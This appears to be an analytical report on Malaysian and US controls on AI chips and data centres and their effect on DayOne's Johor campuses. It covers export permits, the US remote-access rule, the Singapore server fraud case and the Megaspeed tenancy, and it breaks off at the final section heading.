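# Malaysian regulation of AI chips and data centres and its effect on DayOne

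## DayOne's business in Johor and who regulates it

DayOne Data Centers builds data centres and leases them to large technology companies. It is based in Singapore, but more than four-fifths of its revenue comes from Malaysia, and its largest operations are in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Data centres like these can hold AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, and the United States restricts who may buy them. Since 2025 Malaysia has added its own rules on chips that leave the country and on the electricity and water that data centres use.

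DayOne rents data centre space to tenants and is directly affected by rules about land and power. Its tenants normally bring their own chips, so a rule about chips may not affect DayOne, or may affect it only through a tenant who can no longer get them.

### From GDS's foreign arm to a separate company

DayOne began inside GDS Holdings, one of China's biggest data centre operators. In 2021, GDS secured sites at Nusajaya Tech Park in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, according to a company history in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In May 2022, GDS registered the company that became GDS International to hold everything it built outside mainland China.

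Two funding rounds in 2024 raised US$1.9 billion from outside investors and reduced GDS's stake to about 52.7% and then, in December, 35.6%. From then on GDS no longer consolidated the unit in its accounts and could not appoint a majority of its directors, as Reuters reported in *Data centre operator DayOne aims to raise over $1 billion, sources say* (2025). The unit took the name DayOne on 1 January 2025. A third round raised another US$4.5 billion across 2025 and 2026, and DayOne bought back some of GDS's shares. The investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse now hold 19.5% each and GDS holds 19.4%, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *字节御用数据中心，要IPO了* (2026).

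DayOne told Reuters that it is outside GDS's corporate structure and has its own management, board and investors. The shareholdings confirm that GDS does not control DayOne, though its stake is almost equal to those of the two largest owners. William Huang, the founder of GDS, remained chairman after the company was renamed DayOne and still held the post when it opened its Nusajaya campus. Lim Ah Doo was chairman by June 2026. DayOne's separation from GDS matters because US chip controls are stricter for companies with a Chinese parent.

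### What DayOne sells

DayOne is a wholesale data centre operator that rents space, power and cooling by the megawatt to a few very large customers. In *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, written for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, 郑 (2026) explains that DayOne usually starts with a customer's demand, then obtains land and electricity to match, builds, and collects fees under a long contract. Sometimes it buys land well before it builds. DayOne paid the Malaysian property group Paragon Globe RM398 million for 65 acres near its first campus, and Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya* still lists the plot as banked land.

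Construction takes between 8.5 and 12 months, a speed that 智东西 attributes to prefabricated modules. The tenant then installs and runs its own servers, including the chips in them, while DayOne looks after the building and guarantees agreed levels of service. DayOne generally passes on the cost of the electricity the tenant uses, so its own money is mostly in land, construction, electrical equipment and cooling.

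Most contracts last 10 to 15 years on "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer owes the contracted sum whether or not it uses everything it reserved. A tenant that reserves 100 megawatts (MW) but fills only 60 with servers pays for the electricity those 60 consume, but still owes the fee on all 100. If a new rule stops a tenant from getting chips into Malaysia, the tenant therefore bears the first loss, and DayOne keeps collecting the fee unless the tenant runs out of money or the contract releases it when the law changes.

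Signed contracts protect DayOne's existing income much more than its expansion, which depends on new customers and lenders. According to 郑, DayOne spent US$3.11 billion on property, land rights and construction in the first half of 2026, about six times its revenue, while its operations generated US$14 million in net cash. It plans to raise part of the difference through a US share listing, though in late October 2026 it was reportedly considering a smaller offering or a delay. Banks have been more willing to fund the expansion. Citing Reuters, Hsiao (2026) reports in *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* that a consortium of seven banks lent a further RM15 billion for Johor in October 2026, bringing the total to RM30 billion.

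### Nusajaya and Kempas

DayOne has two campuses in Johor. Nusajaya Tech Park has operated since 2023, and Kempas Tech Park has been under development since 2024, according to w.media's *DayOne seeks to double loan to record US$ 7 billion*. In July 2025 the company's Malaysian general manager, Jimmy Yan, said it was targeting up to 500 MW across the two, according to The Star's *Malaysia to be focus of DayOne's plans* (2025). By the end of January 2026 the company was reporting 390 MW in service in Johor, and DayOne's *Johor, Malaysia Data Center* still gives that figure.

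Later figures cover the whole company, from Hong Kong to Finland, not just Johor. DayOne had 675 MW in service in June 2026 and 962 MW in September, with another 1.3 gigawatts (GW) under construction, due by December 2028, according to ServerNews' *DayOne в ходе подготовки к IPO объявила о планаха* (2026), a Russian summary of the listing documents. DayOne (2026) announced on 14 October that customers were paying for more than 1 GW and had booked 2.3 GW. Revenue gives some idea of Johor's share of these totals. Malaysia supplied 81.5% of DayOne's US$484 million revenue in 2025 and 87.0% of its US$512 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界.

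The amount of AI computing in the Johor buildings is harder to establish. The best public estimate is in *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres. Epoch AI puts the campus at 473 MW of IT power, which is the electricity the servers can draw, and at 584,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, and H100-equivalents are the number of H100s that would perform as many 8-bit operations per second as the campus's chips. The total is about 1.16 × 10²¹ operations per second, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ per H100. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

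Epoch AI estimates how much power each building can support from the cooling equipment visible in satellite and drone images, then checks the result against DayOne's disclosures. It converts power into computing capacity using assumptions about which chips were available at the time and how efficient they were.

| Date in Epoch AI's timeline | Buildings in use | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
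| 31 December 2024 | 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,000 |
| 22 January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 MW | 282,000 |
| 2 October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 MW | 584,000 |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from 27 March 2026, and in early April Epoch AI judged buildings 7 to 10 mostly complete, with work continuing at the edges. It allowed three months to finish them and three more to bring them to full capacity, in October. Just over half of the 584,000 therefore depends on a construction schedule that nobody has confirmed with later satellite images. The schedule is still plausible, because DayOne's capacity in service across all its markets rose by 287 MW between June and September, enough to include the 233 MW that Epoch AI assigns to those four buildings.

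The estimate depends just as much on the choice of chips. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of H100s and the newer Nvidia B300, which gives 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first two buildings and about 1,300 for the rest. If the lower rate applied throughout, the same 473 MW would yield only about 320,000 H100-equivalents. A hall full of ordinary servers, such as those that store and stream video, would add almost nothing to the count. The count could also be too low, because Epoch AI leaves out the three oldest buildings on the campus. It does so because the second phase was reportedly the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. The power figure is more reliable than the chip figure, but neither is evidence of what any particular tenant has installed.

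### The customers

DayOne depends on very few customers. A single customer accounted for 69.4% of its revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 (a Form F-1, which foreign companies use for a US listing). DayOne does not name this customer but describes it as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. 郑 reports that The Information identified it as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The largest customer of GDS, which also relies on big internet firms, brought in about 30% of GDS's revenue from 2023 to 2025.

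By September 2026 ByteDance had reportedly committed to 838 MW at DayOne's sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, for video services and for processing e-commerce transactions. It is not clear how much of this is in Johor. 金融界 links ByteDance to two Finnish campuses with a combined 281 MW. One customer has booked both in full, and they are in the same two towns where TikTok has announced data centres. If that link is right, about 557 MW is split between Malaysia and Thailand. ByteDance's 838 MW is a little over a third of DayOne's total booked capacity, so its share of revenue should fall as other customers move in. The Information puts ByteDance's share of the contracted business for 2027 below half.

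Press reports name DayOne's second-largest customer as Oracle, the American software and cloud company, with 12.3% of revenue in 2025 and 15.1% in the first half of 2026. Oracle rents computing power to other firms, so a lease in its name does not show who uses the servers. The same is true of neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips, house them in data centres and rent out their computing power. DayOne is working with one, the Australian firm Firmus, on a campus in Batam.

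### Why Johor, and why Chinese firms rent there

Singapore is the region's hub for undersea cables and cloud services, but it has little land and imports the fuel for most of its electricity. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019. In 2022 it began approving a small number again under a selective scheme, and GDS won one of the places in 2023. The site DayOne is building there has a capacity of about 20 MW. Johor could offer campuses many times larger, with cheaper land and power, and it is close enough to Singapore for data centres in both places to work as one network with little delay. DayOne gives similar reasons in its marketing, citing land, sites with power ready, and direct connections across the border.

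US export controls give Chinese companies another reason to rent abroad. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. A Chinese company can get around the shortage at home through remote access, which means using a chip's computing power over a network while the chip stays in Malaysia.

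Chip controls are at most part of the reason for ByteDance's presence in Johor. ByteDance became a customer of GDS in 2020 and GDS secured its Johor site in 2021, both before the controls existed. Spending on TikTok's shopping service in Southeast Asia more than quadrupled in 2022, to US$4.4 billion, according to 金融界, and a company with that much business in the region needs servers there with or without the controls. But most of the capacity that Epoch AI counts at Nusajaya came after 2024, when chips had become scarce in China and demand for AI computing had soared. The controls may well be a large part of the reason for those newer buildings, though the published evidence does not show which chips ByteDance uses in them.

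### Who controls what

Different authorities regulate the movement of a chip, its use by a customer and the construction of the building that houses it. BIS has the widest reach because its controls follow American chips abroad. Some of these controls apply regardless of what a company knew, including those on particular items and the ban on unlicensed supply to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of restricted parties. Others depend on knowledge. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, says BIS increasingly emphasises the full definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. A landlord that never buys or ships chips is less exposed to these controls, but its risk increases if it helps with a transfer while ignoring obvious warning signs.

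Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) administers the permit that exporters of US-made AI chips have needed since July 2025. Its agency, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), handles investment approvals. MITI therefore both regulates chip exports and tries to attract data centres. Its minister attended the opening of DayOne's Nusajaya campus.

Electricity is also a federal matter. The Energy Commission regulates it and the utility Tenaga Nasional (TNB) supplies it; DayOne calls itself TNB's largest customer. Other data centre developers face the same requirements. Parvathy S (2025) reports in *Empyrion Digital Secures Regulatory Approval for over 200 MW Hyperscale Data Center* that the Singaporean operator Empyrion Digital needed an electricity supply agreement and approval from a government Data Center Task Force before starting its own campus in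 Nusajaya. The Johor state authorities are involved in land, planning and water.

| Authority | What it controls | Whom its rules bind |
|---|---|---|
| BIS (United States) | Sale, re-export and transfer of controlled American chips; the Entity List | The chip's exporter first, and a tenant that buys or passes on chips; the landlord if it takes a knowing part in a violation |
| MITI | Permits for AI chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it | The chip's exporter, which may be a tenant moving its own servers |
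| MIDA | Investment approvals | The landlord for its campus; a tenant for any investment of its own that needs approval |
| Energy Commission and TNB | Electricity regulation, supply and connection | The landlord; the tenant pays through its power charges |
| Johor state authorities | Land, planning permission and water | The landlord |

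## Permits for AI chips leaving Malaysia

Malaysia had no permit specifically for AI chips until July 2025. By then, a fraud case in Singapore had drawn attention to servers passing through Malaysia, and the United States was considering limits on the chips Malaysia could buy.

### The Singapore server case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers. Alan Wei was chief executive of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology firms, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. Li Ming controlled another firm, Luxuriate Your Life. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025).

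The alleged deception was about who would use the servers. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that prosecutors allege Aperia executives falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. They also allege that Li told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. Suppliers rely on such statements to judge whether US export controls allow a sale.

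The Star's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) reports that Singapore prosecutors told a court in March 2025 that the server fraud case involved transactions worth US$390 million. The servers went from the suppliers to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that it was not clear whether Malaysia was their final destination. Because the charge is fraud, prosecutors have to prove that the statements to suppliers were false, but not that any chip reached China.

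By early March 2025, Malaysia was checking whether anyone had broken its laws, as Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025) reported. In April, Malaysian police began investigating broader US allegations that buyers were diverting AI chips through the country. They are looking at whether Malaysia served as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as proxies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In November 2026, Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail declined to say whether the police had found evidence supporting the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

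Singapore prosecutors widened their case in 2026, charging Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April and four companies in July. Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which prosecutors say Wei bought partly with the proceeds. Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told Alkhatib that their clients will contest all the charges (*Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On 13 November, prosecutors filed 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers that two other companies allegedly acquired from Aperia International. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). No verdict has been reported. DayOne is not among the companies charged, and the reports of the charges do not mention it.

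### Pressure from Washington

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries, including Malaysia, could import. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it (BIS, 2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the limits never applied in practice.

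The new US administration was still worried about diversion, and in early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia introduced its permit on 14 July. The timing suggests that Malaysia hoped to show Washington it could police its own border before the United States cut its supply. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the permit to US pressure. MITI gave a more neutral explanation, telling Parliament that the measure followed a risk-based assessment of global trade, Bernama reported.

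In October 2025 Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to cooperate on export controls. It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect. Either way, Malaysia has not adopted the US controls. In November 2026 MITI said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expects companies in Malaysia to take them into account, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

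### Which chips need a permit

The Strategic Trade Act 2010 requires a permit to export items on a control list, transship them through Malaysia or bring them in transit. Section 12 is a catch-all control for unlisted goods that someone may misuse, and MITI used it for AI chips. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) said this would close regulatory gaps while the ministry considered adding the chips to the list.

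The technical limits are in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it can perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (600 × 8). An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion, so its TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the threshold.

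For less powerful chips, the Directive also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. This stops buyers from avoiding the threshold with large numbers of small but efficient chips. The Directive's overlapping limits come down to three combinations:

| TPP | Performance density needed for the Directive to apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
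| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

A server or circuit board falls under the Directive if any chip inside it does. The Directive exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the maker did not design or market them for data centres. A server that stores and streams video needs no permit under these rules if it contains no AI chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the chip thresholds mirror those in the corresponding US control, so the Malaysian rule covers largely the same hardware that BIS restricts.

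The law firm Rahmat Lim points out in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that MITI's statement refers only to chips of US origin, but the Directive has no such limit. The Directive's wording would also cover a sufficiently powerful chip from the Chinese company Huawei, although MITI continues to describe the rule as one for American chips.

### How a weapons control came to cover commercial chips

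Under the Directive, exporters must notify MITI at least 30 days before a shipment if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do so. If MITI allows the shipment, the exporter applies for a permit and attaches the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

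Read literally, the requirement to notify MITI excludes most commercial trade. A company selling used servers to a Chinese video platform would normally have no reason to suspect a link to a weapons programme. In August 2025 Rahmat Lim concluded that, on a plain reading, such an exporter would not have to notify MITI. Baker McKenzie was unsure how closely MITI would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

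MITI reads its power more broadly. Its July 2025 statement requires a permit for "all exports, tranships and transits" of the chips. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, however, requires exporters to submit an assessment form 30 days ahead if a chip meets the technical limits or they cannot tell whether it does, even if they suspect nothing. The form covers the end user, the intended use, the final destination and any US authorisation for the re-export. MITI then tells the applicant whether the shipment needs a permit.

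Under the guideline, MITI judges the risk of each shipment. The ministry's justification is that advanced AI chips have potential military or weapons uses, even when a particular buyer wants them for something else. The guideline also explains what companies have to report and what counts as notification. In the first days of the rule, an industry representative had told Bernama that companies needed to know this.

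The difference between the law and MITI's practice could matter in court, because a defendant could argue that nothing about a commercial sale suggested weapons and that section 12 therefore never required notice. Prosecutors would have an easier case if the exporter had also lied to customs, which is a separate offence under the Customs Act 1967. A company that fails to comply with section 12 faces a fine of up to RM20 million if it did so knowingly, or up to RM10 million if it did not. An individual who knowingly fails to comply faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and these maximums are halved if the individual did not know.

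Putting the chips on the Act's list would remove this doubt, because a listed item needs a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects. MITI said it was considering this but had not done so a year later. Malaysia notified the measure to the World Trade Organization on 17 July 2026, and the WTO (2026) entry still describes the chips as unlisted. The entry classes the measure as non-automatic export licensing, which means the authorities have discretion to refuse a permit. Malaysia's justifications include the WTO's security exceptions and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

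### Enforcement so far

There appear to be no public figures on how many permits MITI has granted or refused, and no reports of a prosecution under the Directive. The clearest evidence of enforcement is two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. In June 2026, customs seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, it seized another 30 servers worth about RM50 million. Customs said neither shipment had the necessary permit and linked both to a syndicate it suspects of five smuggling attempts.

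Both shipments were in the airport's free commercial zone. Goods can pass through such a zone without entering the domestic market, but MITI's guideline confirms that the Directive applies there. The seizures show that customs is enforcing the permit requirement against goods in transit. They are much weaker evidence about data centres in Johor, because customs believed the servers were on their way from one Asian country to another. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that the government also announced a review in November 2026 of chips that had entered or passed through Malaysia, to check whether companies had re-exported them lawfully.

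### What the rule means for a tenant and for DayOne

The Directive requires anyone who intends to export the chips, transship them or bring them in transit to give notice. Housing chips in its buildings does not by itself give DayOne, as a landlord, any duty under the Directive. DayOne could have a duty if it helped a tenant ship them, because the Directive is addressed to intermediary companies and freight forwarders as well as exporters, and MITI's guideline extends responsibility to "any person involved in such transactions". A landlord arranging transport of a tenant's servers out of Malaysia would be wise to check that MITI has cleared them.

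A tenant that imports AI servers and uses them in Johor needs no Malaysian permit. MITI confirmed in November 2026 that importing AI chips did not require one, and the Directive does not regulate what a company does with chips inside the country. The supplier may still need a US licence, but DayOne does not have to file anything with MITI.

If the tenant later ships those servers to China, it must submit the assessment form 30 days ahead and obtain a permit if MITI requires one. The US licence may be harder to get. In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Such a shipment could therefore be approved, but a tenant in Johor would still have to establish that US rules allowed a re-export from Malaysia.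 The tenant might argue that the Malaysian rule does not apply without a suspected link to weapons, but customs could seize the servers in the meantime.

A faulty chip sent abroad for repair is still an export, and neither the Directive nor the guideline exempts repairs. The fault doesn't change how the chip is classified, because the Directive measures performance by the highest figure the manufacturer claims. The exporter, whether the tenant or a maintenance contractor, therefore has to submit the form and may need a permit. A 30-day wait for each return could leave expensive servers idle, mainly at the tenant's expense. Companies with an internal compliance programme can apply for permits that cover several shipments, but MITI decides case by case.

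The fourth case is real. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train an AI model there and take it home. This plan would need no permit even under the current Directive, because the servers never left Malaysia and the Directive's list covers chips and equipment containing them, not training data or finished models. If the servers had been in a DayOne building, DayOne would have had no duty under the Directive either.

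### The arguments for and against a permit at the exit

The government wants the permit partly to control the chips and partly to protect Malaysia's reputation. Without a permit, MITI had little control over AI chips that companies imported and then sent elsewhere. Malaysia also depends on American suppliers, so its data centres could lose access to new chips if the country became known for diversion. MITI's July 2025 statement warned companies to meet the international obligations that apply to them or risk secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms that deal with a sanctioned party. An export permit addresses these concerns without making it harder to build or fill a data centre. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management told Bernama that the rule would not directly hinder data centre expansion, though companies would have to watch their sourcing and compliance more carefully.

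The permit also lets Malaysia support US controls without formally adopting them. Where US law requires a re-export licence, MITI asks for it with the permit application, so an exporter without one will struggle to get a permit. This licence check is probably the rule's most useful feature for the US government.

The permit did not secure Malaysia's access to chips for long. The United States tightened its controls on exports to Malaysia and several other countries in November 2026, though the permit may have delayed that decision.

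The main objection to the rule is that it does not cover the use of chips within Malaysia. If the aim of US controls is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, the engineers with their hard drives undermined it as much as a smuggler would. MITI acknowledged this limit when a member of Parliament asked about the use of Huawei chips, replying that private companies' choice and use of AI technology was "not subject to government control", according to Bernama. Supporters of the permit can reasonably answer that stopping illegal exports is worthwhile even if the rule does not control who may rent a server.

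But the lack of any check on imports also weakens the export control. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said the authorities lacked proper records of chip customers in the country (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Without import records, MITI cannot easily tell when chips have gone missing. It has to rely on exporters to apply for permits, customs to find the shipments of those who do not, or information from abroad.

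## Control over who uses chips inside Malaysia

The Malaysian permit applies when a chip leaves the country or passes through it. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor doesn't need a permit, because only data crosses the border. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for much of this use. Malaysia has no equivalent law, but it has told data centre operators to comply with the American rules and to avoid certain companies on the US Entity List. These instructions matter more to DayOne than the permit does, because they affect which tenants it can have.

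### From the buyer of a chip to its user

US law long treated renting a computer differently from exporting one. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that required a licence to ship to China.

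Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company is located elsewhere. The AI diffusion rule later moved part of this requirement into a section of the regulations that BIS then said it would not enforce, and exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been acquiring chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

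Until further notice, the guidance let genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with US rules keep using, storing and servicing the chips they already had. It also didn't restrict remote access. A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy Nvidia chips for a DayOne hall, but it could still have rented the same chips from a neocloud.

### The US rule of 19 November 2026

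BIS closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" in the release's title is the US administration's current term for AI.

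The rule creates two licence requirements, one of which depends on where the chips are going. Anyone exporting or re-exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, now needs a licence. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This requirement excludes chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports.

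The other requirement depends on who will use the chips, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary. BIS will decide applications case by case.

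The two requirements overlap. For a new shipment of advanced chips to a hall in Johor, they work out as follows:

| Buyer of the chips | Main user | Licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| American company | American customers | No, if the supplier meets the reporting requirements |
| American company | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, because of the user |
| Malaysian neocloud | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the destination |
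| Malaysian neocloud | Chinese AI developer, above the threshold | Yes, for both reasons |

Oracle, DayOne's second-largest customer, could therefore still bring chips to Johor for its own use or for American clients. But if it rented a large number of the chips to a Chinese AI company, its American headquarters would not exempt it.

### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* supports this figure, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each. At that rate, 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, are enough to exceed the threshold.

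The threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents is very low for a company of DayOne's size. At the densities Epoch AI assumes for the Nusajaya campus, that many chips need about 1.1 MW in the older buildings and 0.6 MW in the newer ones. Almost any large hall full of AI chips would exceed the threshold if one Chinese company had the use of it. In 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly rented 300 servers in Malaysia to train a model on data from hard drives. If each server held eight H100s, their combined TPP was about three times the limit. The new US rule could apply to a similar arrangement today.

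Splitting chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep a tenant under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share work and data as a single system. A tenant that ran DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses this way would have to count the chips at both together.

### What the rule requires of existing data centres

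The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data centre later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The wording does not make clear whether continuing without a licence would itself be a violation or would only put future chip supplies at risk. Morrison Foerster add that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users, so operators may also face problems over past contracts.

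The rule is less clear about what a landlord must do. DayOne's tenants own the servers and decide who can log in, so DayOne could reasonably argue that the tenants provide the computing power and should apply for the licence. But BIS says that data centre owners and operators may also need a licence, and it expects them to investigate who owns or controls their customers. A landlord that knows its tenant is a neocloud serving Chinese AI companies would be taking a risk by assuming that the rule applies only to the tenant.

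### Could ByteDance use the exception?

The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. BIS exempts these systems because it considers them less of a national security threat. The exception could matter a great deal to DayOne, because its largest customer, ByteDance, reportedly wants the capacity for video services and e-commerce.

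Some of that work fits the exception well. TikTok uses a recommender system to choose each user's next video, and its shopping service can use one to choose products. Storing videos and processing payments are not recommendation, but ordinary servers can do both. The rule covers only advanced chips and equipment containing them. Training a general-purpose language model or a video generator would be much harder to describe as recommendation, even if ByteDance later used the model in TikTok.

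The difficult case is a group of chips that recommends videos during the day and trains a language model at night. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) notes that the exception has conditions. ByteDance would probably need records of what the chips were doing to show that it met those conditions. DayOne would not normally have such records, since its meters measure a hall's electricity use, not what the servers are computing.

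The exception applies to BIS's control on data centre users and does not appear to remove the separate licence requirements for shipping chips to Malaysia or selling them to a company with a Chinese parent. It would therefore help ByteDance more with chips already in Johor than with new ones.

Several facts that would settle the matter are not public, including how many advanced chips ByteDance uses in DayOne's buildings, who owns them, how much of the chips' computing time goes to recommendation systems, and whether anyone has applied for a licence. "Video and e-commerce" is too broad to show that the exception covers ByteDance's work in Johor, though it makes a partial exemption plausible.

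### Megaspeed and its Malaysian unit

Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud that gives Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China.

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence would violate US export controls, but BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that those controls did not cover arrangements like letting Alibaba use chips in Johor over a network.

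Megaspeed denies the allegations. In a statement dated 12 November, its chairman and chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, welcomed "appropriate government scrutiny" and said the company was committed to following US law.

On the same day, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quoted him as saying "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres. His position was consistent with the limits of the Malaysian permit.

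The government's position changed within a week. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari said that data centre operators should comply with the new US rule, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had explained the requirements. He still had no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally. An investigation could look for such exports, but remote access would still not be an offence under Malaysian law.

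The United States then added Megaspeed and several of its units, including Speedmatrix, to the Entity List.

### What Malaysia told operators to do

On 24 November MITI had its investment agency, MIDA, contact data centre operators about seven companies on the US list, including Megaspeed. The operators were not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) describes this as advice and Tan refers to an advisory, but Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls it an order.

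It probably has no legal force of its own. MITI said the same month that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and less than two weeks earlier Johari could not identify a law that applied to Speedmatrix. Neither MITI nor MIDA appears to have announced a penalty for operators that refuse. But operators that want to expand have good reason to comply, because MIDA handles investment approvals.

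MITI also went further than the Entity List by asking operators to end the whole relationship. A listing restricts the supply of American goods and technology, but it does not directly prohibit a Malaysian landlord from renting out a data hall.

### DayOne ends the Speedmatrix tenancy

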